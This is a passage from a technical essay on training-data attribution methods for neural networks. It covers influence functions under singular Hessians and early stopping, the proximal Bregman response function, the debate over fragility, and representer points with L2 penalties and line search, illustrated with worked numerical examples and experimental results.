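A third remedy leaves out the flat directions. Schioppa and colleagues point out that if H is singular, one can hold the parameters fixed in the directions with zero eigenvalues and apply the formula to the others, where H is invertible. Finding all of these directions in a large network is impractical, so they use the Arnoldi iteration, which repeatedly multiplies vectors by the Hessian to find the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. In their experiments, they ran 64 iterations and kept 32 directions. This took up to two hours, and scoring the training data then took a few minutes.

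In the three-direction example, keeping two directions means keeping the eigenvalues 2 and −0.5, since they are ranked by absolute value. The score becomes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The enormous term is gone, but the remaining negative eigenvalue now makes the score negative. The method handles near-zero eigenvalues but not negative ones, unless the user drops those as well.

It also assumes that the parameters do not move in the directions it discards, which are those where the loss on the other examples curves least. Wang and colleagues split their estimates into high- and low-curvature components and found that the low-curvature components were essential for good scores. They also warn against stopping an iterative inversion too early, because this acts as hidden damping and mostly suppresses those components. Small eigenvalues are the least stable part of the calculation but also among the most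 informative, so removing them loses accuracy.

### Replacing the inverse with a covariance

Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse by looking at a cloud of parameter settings around θ̂. The probability of a setting θ in the cloud is proportional to

exp(−Σ l_i(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²)

so settings with a low training loss are likely, and a pull of strength γ keeps the cloud near the trained parameters. The local Bayesian influence of z on q is minus the covariance of l_z and l_q over this cloud. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving z more weight should lower the loss on q.

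A covariance can replace the inverse Hessian, as the case of a single direction shows. If the total training loss has curvature μ in that direction, the cloud is a bell curve with variance 1/(μ + γ). The cloud is wide where curvature is low and narrow where it is high, so its covariance already includes the division by curvature, and no Hessian has to be computed. Kreer and colleagues prove that, to leading order around a local minimum, the result is the damped influence formula, with γ as the damping. The exact covariance also includes higher-order effects, and its definition does not require a stationary point.

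The samples come from a noisy form of gradient descent that starts at θ̂. Each step combines the gradient of a random batch with the pull toward θ̂, then adds random noise. The method records the losses on all the training examples and queries of interest at each step, and computes their covariances at the end.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on the classifier with 1,972,792 parameters by retraining it 100 times on random subsets of the images, and they repeated the whole experiment five times. The Bayesian scores predicted the outcomes about as well as EK-FAC, a compact layer-by-layer approximation of the Gauss–Newton Hessian. They did slightly better when the pool of training images was small and slightly worse when it was large. Both methods beat the plain dot product of gradients. The correlations between predicted and actual outcomes varied so much across the five repetitions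 that the researchers question either the measure or the ability of influence functions in general to capture the effect of removing data.

The sampler also did not remove the need for damping in this test. The pull was γ = 10,000, and the training loss was weighted as if it came from 200 examples. Relative to the average loss, this is equivalent to damping of δ = 50, far more than the ResNet with an eigenvalue of −5 would have needed. EK-FAC ran with damping of 10⁻⁸, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the inverse with a covariance.

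On language models the results were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts:

| Method | Mean rank correlation with retraining | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian figure was the best from a wide search over settings, and the paper attributes the weak result to the difficulty of sampling. EK-FAC barely improved on the dot product, which uses no curvature. The case for the Bayesian method is stronger on speed, at least for large models. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier, but the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest Pythia models in the comparison, with 400 training texts and 18 queries. The accuracy of the Bayesian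 scores on those models is unknown, because retraining the models to check them would have taken too much computation.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) measures a different quantity. It scores a group of training examples by how much the uncertainty about a query's prediction would grow without them. The method treats the network as linear in its parameters around θ̂ and compresses each example's gradient into a short random summary, so it only inverts small matrices. Each matrix is a sum of non-negative terms plus the identity, which guarantees an inverse, just as damping does for a Gauss–Newton Hessian. The uncertainty depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so a single example's score has no sign. The score could show that the four antelope photographs were relevant to a misclassified antelope, but not whether they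 had helped or harmed the prediction.

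## What the formula measures when training stopped early

Most large networks have a nonzero gradient when training ends, because developers stop early to save computation or avoid overfitting. The influence formula still yields a number for these networks, but it is hard to say what that number means.

### A fit that stops at 2

Take the earlier model with one parameter θ and the targets 1, 2 and 6. Finished training would end at their mean, 3, but suppose that it stops at θ = 2. The gradients of the three losses there are 1, 0 and −4. Their average is −1, so gradient descent would still be raising θ. The Hessian is 1, as before. For the removal of the 6, the formula predicts

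2 + (1/3)·(−4) = 0.67

Retraining to convergence without the 6 gives 1.5. The formula was already inaccurate at the stationary point, where it predicted 2, and stopping early adds a second source of error.

A Newton step on the reduced data makes that cause visible. Taking away the 6 leaves the objective L − l₆/3, where l₆ is the loss on the 6. At θ = 2 its gradient is −1 + 4/3 = 1/3 and its curvature is 2/3, so the step is −0.5 and lands exactly on 1.5. We can split the step according to where the gradient comes from:

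Unfinished training: −(−1)/(2/3) = +1.5

Removal of the 6: −(4/3)/(2/3) = −2

The formula keeps only the removal part. It gives −1.33 instead of −2 because it divides by the full curvature of 1, which is the first-order error described earlier.

Koh and Liang derive this split for models in general. They show that, close to a minimum, a Newton step after reweighting z is roughly −H⁻¹∇L plus ε times the influence of z on the parameters. The first term is the same whichever example is removed, so leaving it out shifts every prediction by the same amount and preserves the differences between examples. In our case, retraining without the 1, the 2 or the 6 gives 4, 3.5 or 1.5, while the formula predicts 2.33, 2 or 0.67, which are the wrong sizes but in the right order.

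The sign of an effect is less reliable than the order. Suppose the query has target 4, so its loss at θ = 2 is 2. The training target 2 has zero gradient there, so the formula gives it no influence. Retraining without it lowers the query's loss to 0.125, which makes the target 2 look harmful, but most of that improvement comes from finishing the training, which would have lowered the loss to 0.5 even with all three targets.

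Retraining is ambiguous for an unfinished model. If the original run started at θ = 0, a second run with the same step size and number of steps but without the 6 would stop at 1. That may be a fairer comparison than 1.5, but it depends on the starting point and the length of training, which do not appear in the formula.

### Holding the gradient constant

One way to give the number a meaning is to change the equation that defines θ(ε). Theorem 1 of Schioppa and colleagues, which we met in connection with singular Hessians, does this by holding the gradient at its stopping value instead of setting it to zero:

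∇L(θ(ε)) + ε·∇l_z(θ(ε)) = ∇L(θ̂)

The right-hand side does not depend on ε, so its derivative with respect to ε is zero, and the slope is again −H⁻¹∇l_z. This argument does not assume convexity.

For the fit stopped at 2, the equation is (θ − 3) + ε(θ − 6) = −1, which gives

θ(ε) = (2 + 6ε)/(1 + ε)

The curve has slope 4 at ε = 0, as the influence formula requires, and reaches θ = 0 at ε = −1/3. The formula's value of 0.67 is therefore a first-order estimate of 0, just as its value of 2 was a first-order estimate of 1.5 when training had finished.

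The theorem makes the formula well defined, but the curve seems to have little practical use, because no ordinary training procedure stops when the gradient equals a prescribed vector. Schioppa and colleagues point out that even when θ̂ is a stationary point, so that the curve consists of stationary points, retraining is not guaranteed to end on it. They think influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps, because small differences between two runs grow as training continues.

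### An objective that the stopped model already minimises

Bae and colleagues change the objective instead. They replace the training loss with one for which the stopped parameters, θₛ, are already optimal, and then reweight z as usual:

(1/n)·Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + ε·l_z(θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise this objective for each ε. Removing z again corresponds to ε = −1/n.

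The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training set. Let u be the output for example i under the parameters θ, let uₛ be the output under θₛ, and write ℓᵢ for the loss as a function of the output. The Bregman divergence is then

Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(u) − ℓᵢ(uₛ) − ∇ℓᵢ(uₛ)·(u − uₛ)

This divergence is the height of the loss above its tangent at the stopped model's output. The usual losses are convex in the output, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For the squared loss it is ½(u − uₛ)², which does not depend on the target. For the usual classification loss, minimising it amounts to training with the stopped model's predicted probabilities as labels. The divergence therefore penalises changes to the model's mistakes as well as to its correct predictions.

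The second term takes weight away from z. When ε = −1/n, the nonlinear part of l_z cancels against z's own divergence, leaving a constant push on the output for z in the direction that raises its loss. The third term comes from damping and pulls the parameters towards their trained values.

With ε = 0, only the first and third terms remain. Neither can be negative and both are zero at θₛ, so θₛ is a global minimiser whether or not training had converged, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains. The zero gradient that the classical derivation needs now holds by construction, and the implicit function theorem gives

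dθ/dε = −(G + δI)⁻¹∇l_z

The Gauss–Newton Hessian G appears here without further approximation. The other part of the Hessian, R, weights the network's own curvature by the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. The gradient of Dᵢ with respect to the outputs is zero at θₛ, so R vanishes. Replacing H with G + δI therefore gives the exact slope of the PBRF, but it involves two approximations if the aim is to predict retraining.

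In the three-target example, each divergence is ½(θ − 2)². Without damping, the PBRF for the removal of the 6 minimises

½(θ − 2)² − (1/3)·½(θ − 6)²

The gradient, (θ − 2) − (θ − 6)/3, is zero at θ = 0, which is also where the constant-gradient curve ended. The two curves must agree when the outputs are linear in the parameters and there is no damping, because the gradient of the average divergence is then ∇L(θ) − ∇L(θₛ). In a network with several layers they differ, because the slope of one curve involves H and the slope of the other involves G.

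Repeating the targets many times and removing a single 6 shows which quantity the formula tracks:

| Number of targets n | Formula | PBRF | Retraining to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1.867 | 1.862 | 2.897 |
| 300 | 1.98667 | 1.98662 | 2.98997 |

As n grows, the formula approaches the PBRF, and its distance from the retrained value approaches 1, which is how far θ still had to move when training stopped. With 300 targets, retraining without one 6 raises θ by 0.99, even though that 6 had been pulling θ upwards.

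### The dispute over fragility

The first test on an unfinished network was encouraging. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network trained for 500,000 iterations on a tenth of MNIST. The network had not converged, since another 500,000 iterations lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They retrained it for 30,000 steps from the stopped parameters, so each measured change included some effect of the extra training. The correlation may have stayed high because a shift common to every run does not alter it. But the network had only 2,616 parameters and little training left to do.

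In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) examined how far this success extends. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining when the network was trained with weight decay, but only 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. These networks were trained to convergence, so early stopping probably does not explain the decline.

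They then moved to larger networks, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For the test image with the highest loss, they compared predicted and actual effects for the 40 most influential training images. With weight decay, the correlations were:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
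| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The correlations also depended on which images were chosen. For a test image with a typical loss, LeNet's correlation on MNIST was 0.28 instead of 0.83. The small convolutional network's correlations were lower for training images of moderate influence than for the most influential ones.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both test images they tried. Here they doubted the retraining results as well as the formula. When they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to have a detectable effect among changes that large. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence against influence functions, and much stronger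 evidence that retraining without a single example is a poor way to test them on an unfinished model of that scale. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times from different random starting points. It found no significant effect of width or depth, and attributes the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, it calculated influence for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. This makes the problem convex, so depth was less likely to cause difficulties than in the original experiment. The result is a useful warning about relying on single runs, but it does not clearly refute the earlier finding.

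On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues found the same sharp decline in larger networks, but they question the test itself. They show two cases with a rank correlation of about 0.85. In one, the predicted and actual changes match except in scale, and in the other they differ widely. They also tracked a test image's loss while retraining from the trained parameters. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which suggests that the network was leaving the region the formula describes. They admit that they don't know exactly where or why the testing procedure fails. Their results weaken the case that influence functions fail, but provide no evidence that they work in large networks.

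### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues tried to find out where the disagreement comes from. They deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. For each deletion, they computed a series of models from the retrained model to the influence estimate, changing one thing at each step. They then measured how much the outputs on the training set changed from each model to the next. The table gives the results for two convolutional networks and an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), all on MNIST images.

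| Source | What changes at this link | AlexNet | VGG13 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins at the stopped parameters, not the original starting point | 13.40 | 7.39 | 20.74 |
| Proximity gap | The objective gains the damping term | 0.00 | 4.87 | 14.33 |
| Non-convergence gap | Bregman divergences replace the training loss | 0.12 | 8.60 | 11.41 |
| Linearisation error | A linear network and quadratic losses replace the real ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
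| Solver error | An iterative method approximates the inverse | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

For logistic regression, all five terms were zero to three decimal places. For the networks, the first three were the largest. Bae and colleagues call the first three gaps rather than errors because each is a difference between two targets. The PBRF comes after the third term, so only the last two separate it from the influence estimate.

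The non-convergence gap arises because the parameters are not at a stationary point, and its size varies widely between networks. It is under 1 percent of the total in AlexNet, but it is the largest of the five gaps in VGG13, ResNet-20 and a small transformer language model. The transformer began to overfit after a few epochs, so training it to convergence would have been a bad idea. In a fully connected network, training for more epochs reduced the gap, as expected.

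The warm-start gap would remain even at an exact stationary point, because a fresh run may find a different minimum. For AlexNet, this gap accounts for nearly all of the mismatch, so training to convergence would have done little to help the formula predict retraining from scratch. The five figures are distances, and the differences they measure can partly cancel, so their sum is an upper limit on the total mismatch.

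A second experiment compared the predicted changes in test loss with three possible targets. The correlations on MNIST were:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the stopped parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MLP) | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

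A few outliers probably produced the MLP's −0.55, since its rank correlation is 0.01, so the negative figures do not mean that the formula predicts effects in the wrong direction. Randomly chosen examples also tend to have small effects, which random variation between runs can hide. This may be why LeNet does so much worse here than in the experiment of Basu and colleagues, who chose the most influential images. The runs from scratch were also 1.5 times as long as the original training, so they measured the combined effect of the removal and the extra training.

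The agreement in the PBRF column is the more secure finding, since it is high for all five networks. It is weaker for rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, and that they accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. On this view, the earlier studies tested influence functions against what Hammoudeh and Lowd call the "wrong question".

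### Is the PBRF worth knowing?

A good approximation to the PBRF is useful only if the PBRF itself is useful. Bae and colleagues defined the PBRF so that influence functions would be its first-order approximation, so some agreement between the two is expected. The experiments also show that the approximation holds in a real network when a whole example is removed, which the definition does not guarantee. But the experiments do not show that the PBRF is what a user wants to know.

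The three-target example gives reason for doubt. The PBRF without the 6 is 0, which is below both remaining targets, and no model fully trained on 1 and 2 would predict it. It is this low because the substitute objective treats the stopped model's prediction of 2 as correct for every example and then pushes the prediction away from 6. The PBRF also depends on the damping, and with δ = 1 it is 1.2.

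In a deep network, the PBRF may also miss the most interesting effects. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the damped Gauss–Newton formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to the paper, influence functions are likely to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of a model's representations, because the PBRF is local. The paper checks its algorithms against the PBRF but leaves open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena of interest. If a set of examples caused a network to learn a new mechanism halfway through training, retraining without them might produce a very different model. The PBRF may not capture that difference, because it starts from a model that already has the mechanism and penalises any change in its predictions.

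The case for the PBRF is strongest when retraining would mostly measure something irrelevant. In the example with 300 targets, the retrained value almost entirely reflects training that the original model never received. Bae and colleagues regard this part of the result as a nuisance, and for an unfinished model they are surely right. They add that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need an exact prediction of retraining. The PBRF also gives researchers a fixed standard for comparing ways of inverting the Hessian, which keeps the solver's errors separate from differences between targets.

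Two other approaches also address the faults of ordinary retraining, but keep the link to retraining that the PBRF gives up. The first fixes the starting point and the order of the data, so that two runs differ only in the weights on the examples. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) does this for a model that learns arithmetic, and differentiates through the training steps to predict the result. To check the predictions, it resumes training from a stored state with the same data order. In one configuration, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was 0.96. In the second approach, Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the randomness and ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution of trained models. In one regression task, the example whose removal changed the distribution most had only a modest effect on the average prediction.

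Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging scores over several trained models can help with the warm-start gap, and they recommend using a different attribution method for the non-convergence gap. A more accurate inverse Hessian probably won't be enough to predict the effect of retraining a network whose training stopped early.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested usefulness more directly in 2026, without adopting either target. They trained GPT-2-type language models with and without all the sentences that showed a particular property, such as reflexive pronouns that must agree with their subject, to check whether a model had learned the property from those sentences. They then examined whether the same sentences received high influence scores. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and the result varied with the property, the method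 and the size of the model. The scores were similarities between normalised gradients, so they could rank sentences but not predict how large an effect removing them would have.

That level of accuracy is enough for a developer who wants a shortlist of images whose labels a person will check. But the claim about the antelopes was that a network would have classified them correctly if it had never seen four particular photographs, and testing that requires training a network without those photographs. An accurate PBRF estimate would show only that the existing network's antelope score rises when we adjust the network to undo the photographs' effect while keeping its other predictions nearly fixed.

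## Representer points, the L2 penalty and the line search

The influence formula still gives a value when training stops early, but the representer decomposition is exact only at a stationary point of its penalised last-layer objective. Its accuracy therefore depends on how close the refit gets to that point.

### The theorem and its proof

The idea comes from kernel methods, which make predictions from similarities between inputs. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola proved in 2001 that if the objective penalises large functions, the best function in a broad class is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Their theorem does not apply to deep networks, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. Yeh and colleagues worked around this limitation by using the network's last layer, which is linear in the features it receives.

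Let fᵢ be the feature vector that the lower layers compute for training example i, so that its class scores are Θ₁fᵢ. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to those scores. The objective for the refit is

(1/n)·Σ lᵢ + λ‖Θ₁‖²

The theorem holds at any stationary point of this objective with λ > 0. There, the scores of a query q with features f_q are

Θ₁f_q = Σ αᵢ(fᵢ·f_q), where αᵢ = −gᵢ/(2λn)

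The proof takes three lines. The weights affect the loss on example i only through the scores Θ₁fᵢ, so by the chain rule the gradient of that loss with respect to Θ₁ is gᵢfᵢᵀ. The gradient of the penalty is 2λΘ₁. At a stationary point the two parts add up to zero:

(1/n)·Σ gᵢfᵢᵀ + 2λΘ₁ = 0

Solving for the weights gives Θ₁ = Σ αᵢfᵢᵀ, and multiplying both sides by f_q gives the theorem.

Each αᵢ has one entry per class. With the usual classification loss, gᵢ is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. An example therefore has a positive weight for its own class and negative weights for the others, and these weights are largest in magnitude for examples that the refitted model gets badly wrong. The weights are the same for every query, and only the similarity fᵢ·f_q changes.

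Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for a stationary point in all the network's parameters, but their proof uses only the gradient with respect to Θ₁, the last layer's weights, so they can freeze the lower layers and refit the last layer alone. The L2 penalty ensures that this convex problem has exactly one stationary point.

The formula differs slightly in other papers. Hammoudeh and Lowd write the penalty with a factor of λ/2, so their λ is twice as large for the same refit. In their appendix, Pruthi and colleagues take the gradient of the loss at the query instead of at the training example. Every training example would then have the same weight, and the terms would not add up to the score. This is probably a slip, because they rank training images by the size of α in their experiments.

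### Why λ must be positive

With λ = 0, the weights disappear from the stationary-point equation, leaving Σ gᵢfᵢᵀ = 0. This shows that the examples' gradients cancel, but it doesn't give an expression for Θ₁.

In the model with one parameter θ and the targets 1, 2 and 6, every input has the single feature 1, so the score is θ. The refit ends at θ = 3/(1 + 2λ), which approaches 3 as λ approaches zero.

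| λ | Refitted θ | Term for target 1 | Term for target 2 | Term for target 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.73 | −5.76 | −2.42 | 10.91 |
| 0.005 | 2.97 | −65.68 | −32.34 | 100.99 |

The three terms add up to θ in every row. As λ shrinks, θ approaches the ordinary mean, 3, while the terms grow without limit and nearly cancel. The term for the target 2 changes sign. A network that can fit every example almost perfectly largely avoids this growth, because its gᵢ shrink along with λ.

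The first row also shows how a term differs from a leave-one-out effect. The target 6 accounts for the whole score of 1.5, but refitting without it gives a score of 0.75, not 0.

The penalty has two further uses. First, if a feature is zero for every training image, the weights on it do not affect the training loss. Without a penalty they keep their random starting values, which no sum of training features can reproduce. The penalty pulls them to zero. Second, the penalty guarantees that a stationary point exists. Once a last layer classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the usual classification loss, so without a penalty the weights would grow without limit.

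The proof needs the L2 penalty because its gradient is proportional to the weights, so one can solve for them. The gradient of an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, gives only their signs. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) extends the theorem to L1 and some other penalties. In this extension, one must project the training example and the query onto a smaller space that depends on the fitted model before measuring their similarity.

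### What a leftover gradient does to the sum

Yeh and colleagues write that the method needs a stationary point "with high precision", but they do not work out how high. We can derive this, which their paper does not do, by repeating their proof with a leftover gradient r in place of zero:

(1/n)·Σ gᵢfᵢᵀ + 2λΘ₁ = r

Solving for Θ₁ and multiplying by f_q now gives

Θ₁f_q = Σ αᵢ(fᵢ·f_q) + r f_q/(2λ)

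The sum over training examples leaves out the last term, whose size can reach ‖r‖·‖f_q‖/(2λ). If λ = 0.001, the leftover gradient r has size 0.01 and the feature vector f_q has length 10, the error in a class score can be as large as 0.01 × 10/0.002 = 50. That is large, since a lead of only 5 over the next class means odds of about 150 to 1. To keep the error below 0.1, the refit would have to reduce the size of the gradient to below 0.00002.

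The terms can miss the score by a wide margin even when the gradient is only 0.01, which may pass for convergence in ordinary training, and the weights may be close to their final values. In the three-target example with λ = 0.005, suppose the refit stops at θ = 2.96, about 0.01 short of the stationary point. The three terms then add up to 4, so they miss the score by 1.04. In general, an error in the weights along a direction where the training loss has curvature μ produces a mismatch 1 + μ/(2λ) times as large, and this factor is 101 here.

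The same equation shows why the refit is necessary. Suppose someone trains a last layer to an exact stationary point without a penalty, then applies the representer formula with some chosen λ. The training examples' gradients sum to zero at that point, so the formula's terms also sum to zero for every query, whatever its score. The terms might still rank the training examples usefully, but they would no longer decompose the query's score. Hammoudeh and Lowd also expect poor estimates without the refit, because a network's last layer has seldom converged when training ends.

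*DV-Lens* (2026) calculates how a model's loss changes when one set of weights replaces another. At a stationary point under weight decay of strength ω, the main term in this change is ω‖Δ‖², where Δ is the difference between the two sets. Away from a stationary point, this term can be off by up to the size of the leftover gradient times ‖Δ‖. The relative error again depends on how large the leftover gradient is compared with the penalty.

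Yeh and colleagues checked their decomposition on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 image classifier and λ = 0.001. They summed the terms for each image to get class scores, converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with the network's output. The correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images, which suggests that the refit had converged well. But most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where even a sizeable error in a score barely changes the probability, so comparing the scores directly would have been a stricter test.

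### Backtracking line search

Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples and takes a step of preset length. Because the batches differ, the parameters usually keep moving around the stationary point instead of settling on it. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend finishing with full gradients and a line search. The simplest version is backtracking:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective over all the training examples, and take the opposite direction, D.
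2. Try a step of length t = 1, and evaluate the objective at Θ₁ + tD.
3. Accept the step if the objective has fallen by at least a fixed fraction of what the gradient predicts, which is t‖D‖².
4. Otherwise, shorten t and try again from the same starting point.
5. After accepting a step, return to the beginning, and stop once the gradient is small enough.

Typical settings, which appear in analisis-numerico-computo-cientifico's *Source code for opt.compute_step_size*, are a fraction of 0.15 in step 3 and halving t in step 4.

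In the three-target example with λ = 0.5, the objective at θ = 3 is 6.83 and its gradient is 3. A full step leads to θ = 0, where the objective is again 6.83, so the search rejects it. Half a step leads to θ = 1.5, where the objective is 4.58. The search accepts this step because the objective has fallen enough, and here θ = 1.5 happens to be the exact minimum. The search needed one gradient and three evaluations of the objective.

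The comparison in step 3 makes sense only if both values of the objective come from the same examples. If the search used a different random batch for each, the objective might appear to fall just because the second batch was easier. Pruthi and colleagues therefore note that the line search requires the full batch.

Yeh and colleagues offer L-BFGS as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent moves straight downhill, which works badly when the objective is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from the last few changes in the weights and the corresponding changes in the gradient, so it can take longer steps in flat directions and needs fewer line searches. It still needs some, because it has to choose how far to go at each step. The L-BFGS library on Docs.rs does this with a line search and offers backtracking as one option.

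### What the refit costs in time and memory

Each step of the refit needs a gradient over the whole training set and then at least one evaluation of the objective. Because the lower layers are frozen, one can compute the features once and store them, rather than running all the images through the network again for every evaluation, which would be slow.

The trial steps can be cheaper still. An exercise in Purdue University's *homework 7*, from an optimisation course, asks students to speed up a line search by computing an expensive matrix product once and reusing it. The same saving applies here because the last layer is linear. After a step of length t, the scores of example i are

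Θ₁fᵢ + t·Dfᵢ

Both products are the same for every t. With 50,000 images, 512 features and 10 classes, computing Dfᵢ for all the images takes 256 million multiplications, while each further trial takes only about half a million, plus the computation of the loss. This shortcut does not work for the lower layers, because their parameters affect the scores nonlinearly.

Storage depends on the number of examples, features and classes. At four bytes per number, the features in this example take up about 100 megabytes, which any laptop can hold. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, with 1.28 million images, 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the features need about 10 gigabytes, and the two sets of products in the line search add another 10 gigabytes. A language model predicts every token (a word or part of a word), so each token counts as an example and each vocabulary entry as a class. A billion tokens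 with 768 features each would need 3 terabytes, and the scores for a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 200 terabytes.

A program can avoid storing all this by going through the data in batches and adding up their losses and gradients. The result is still the full-batch gradient, because "full batch" only means that every example contributes to it. This saves memory but takes more time, because the program has to recompute the features on every pass.

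### A smaller penalty makes the search longer

How hard the refit is depends on its condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction. If the training loss has curvature 2 in its most curved direction and 0 in its flattest, the condition number is (2 + 2λ)/(2λ). Gradient descent must take steps short enough for the most curved direction, so it moves slowly along the flattest.

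| λ | Condition number | Steps to reduce the error in the flattest direction a thousandfold | Gradient allowed for a score error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 73 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | about 6,900 | 0.00002 |
| 0.00001 | 100,001 | about 691,000 | 0.0000002 |

The step counts are for gradient descent with the largest safe fixed step, and the last column is for feature vectors of length 10. Reducing λ a hundredfold makes the same improvement take about a hundred times as many steps, and the refit must also end with a gradient a hundred times smaller. L-BFGS usually needs far fewer steps, but a small λ slows it down too.

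Yeh and colleagues describe the choice of λ as a trade-off. A small λ lets the refitted model match the original outputs more closely, but convergence may take a long time. On their account, a small λ is the better choice when there is enough computing time.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) complicates that advice. The goal of its experiments was to trace a manipulated prediction back to the poisoned training examples that an attacker had planted. With λ = 0.003, representer points failed on both poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Two random unpoisoned queries with the same predicted label often shared more than 70 percent of their selected images. The paper suggests that a small λ gives too much weight to α, which is the same for every query, and too little to similarity. On the version with 50 poisoned images, the best λ was 30, which raised precision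 to 99.9 percent. But the same value worked poorly on the version with 20 poisoned images, and finding the best λ required knowing in advance which images were poisoned.

The formula for α makes this pattern plausible. When λ is large, the penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, and the refitted model gives every class nearly the same probability. If the refit uses the labels, all examples with the same label then have nearly the same α, so their order depends on similarity alone. This model approximates the original poorly, but similarity can still be a good way to find relevant data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, found that ranking by the similarity of internal representations, without a refit, can beat gradient comparisons that need more compute when selecting data for fine-tuning.

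### The timings of 2018

Yeh and colleagues timed both methods on 50 random test images from each of two datasets, scoring every training image for each query. The figures are averages in seconds:

| Dataset | Representer refit, once | Representer points, per query | Influence functions, per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.09 | 0.10 | 267.08 |
| Animals with Attributes | 12.41 | 0.19 | 172.71 |

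Influence functions need no refit, but they were slower than representer points even for a single query. For 50 queries on CIFAR-10, these averages add up to about 12 seconds for representer points and 3.7 hours for influence functions. A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called the efficiency of representer points "the main reason for my enthusiasm" but found the comparison of explanation quality subjective.

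After the refit, a query needs only one dot product per training example, whereas the influence functions in this test required solving a new problem involving the Hessian for each query. This difference is partly due to implementation. When influence functions are restricted to the last layer, the Hessian can be small enough to invert once and reuse, as Pruthi and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. The computation per query would then be much closer to that of representer points. The influence timings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 248 seconds on CIFAR-10.

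The test also exposed a numerical weakness of influence functions. For more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, every influence score was exactly zero. Yeh and colleagues explain that influence scores can vanish where the loss is flat, which happens when a network is almost certain of its answer. Representer points avoid this problem because they do not use the gradient of the query's loss. Pruthi and colleagues consider it a drawback that representer points explain a score rather than a loss, but here it was an advantage.

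### Was the line search too much trouble?

The L2 penalty makes the representer decomposition possible, but the decomposition is accurate only if training reaches a precise stationary point. Any optimiser that reaches such a point is sufficient, so the penalty does not itself require the complex, memory-intensive line search for which it is criticised. The penalty also makes the point easier to reach, because it adds curvature in the flat directions.

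Pruthi and colleagues give no figures for time or memory, and their complaint is hard to justify for datasets like CIFAR-10, where the refit takes seven seconds and the stored features fit easily in memory. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes the refit as a fairly low-dimensional problem that L-BFGS or a similar optimiser can handle. Gradient tracing also requires storage, because it uses several saved copies of the network's parameters.

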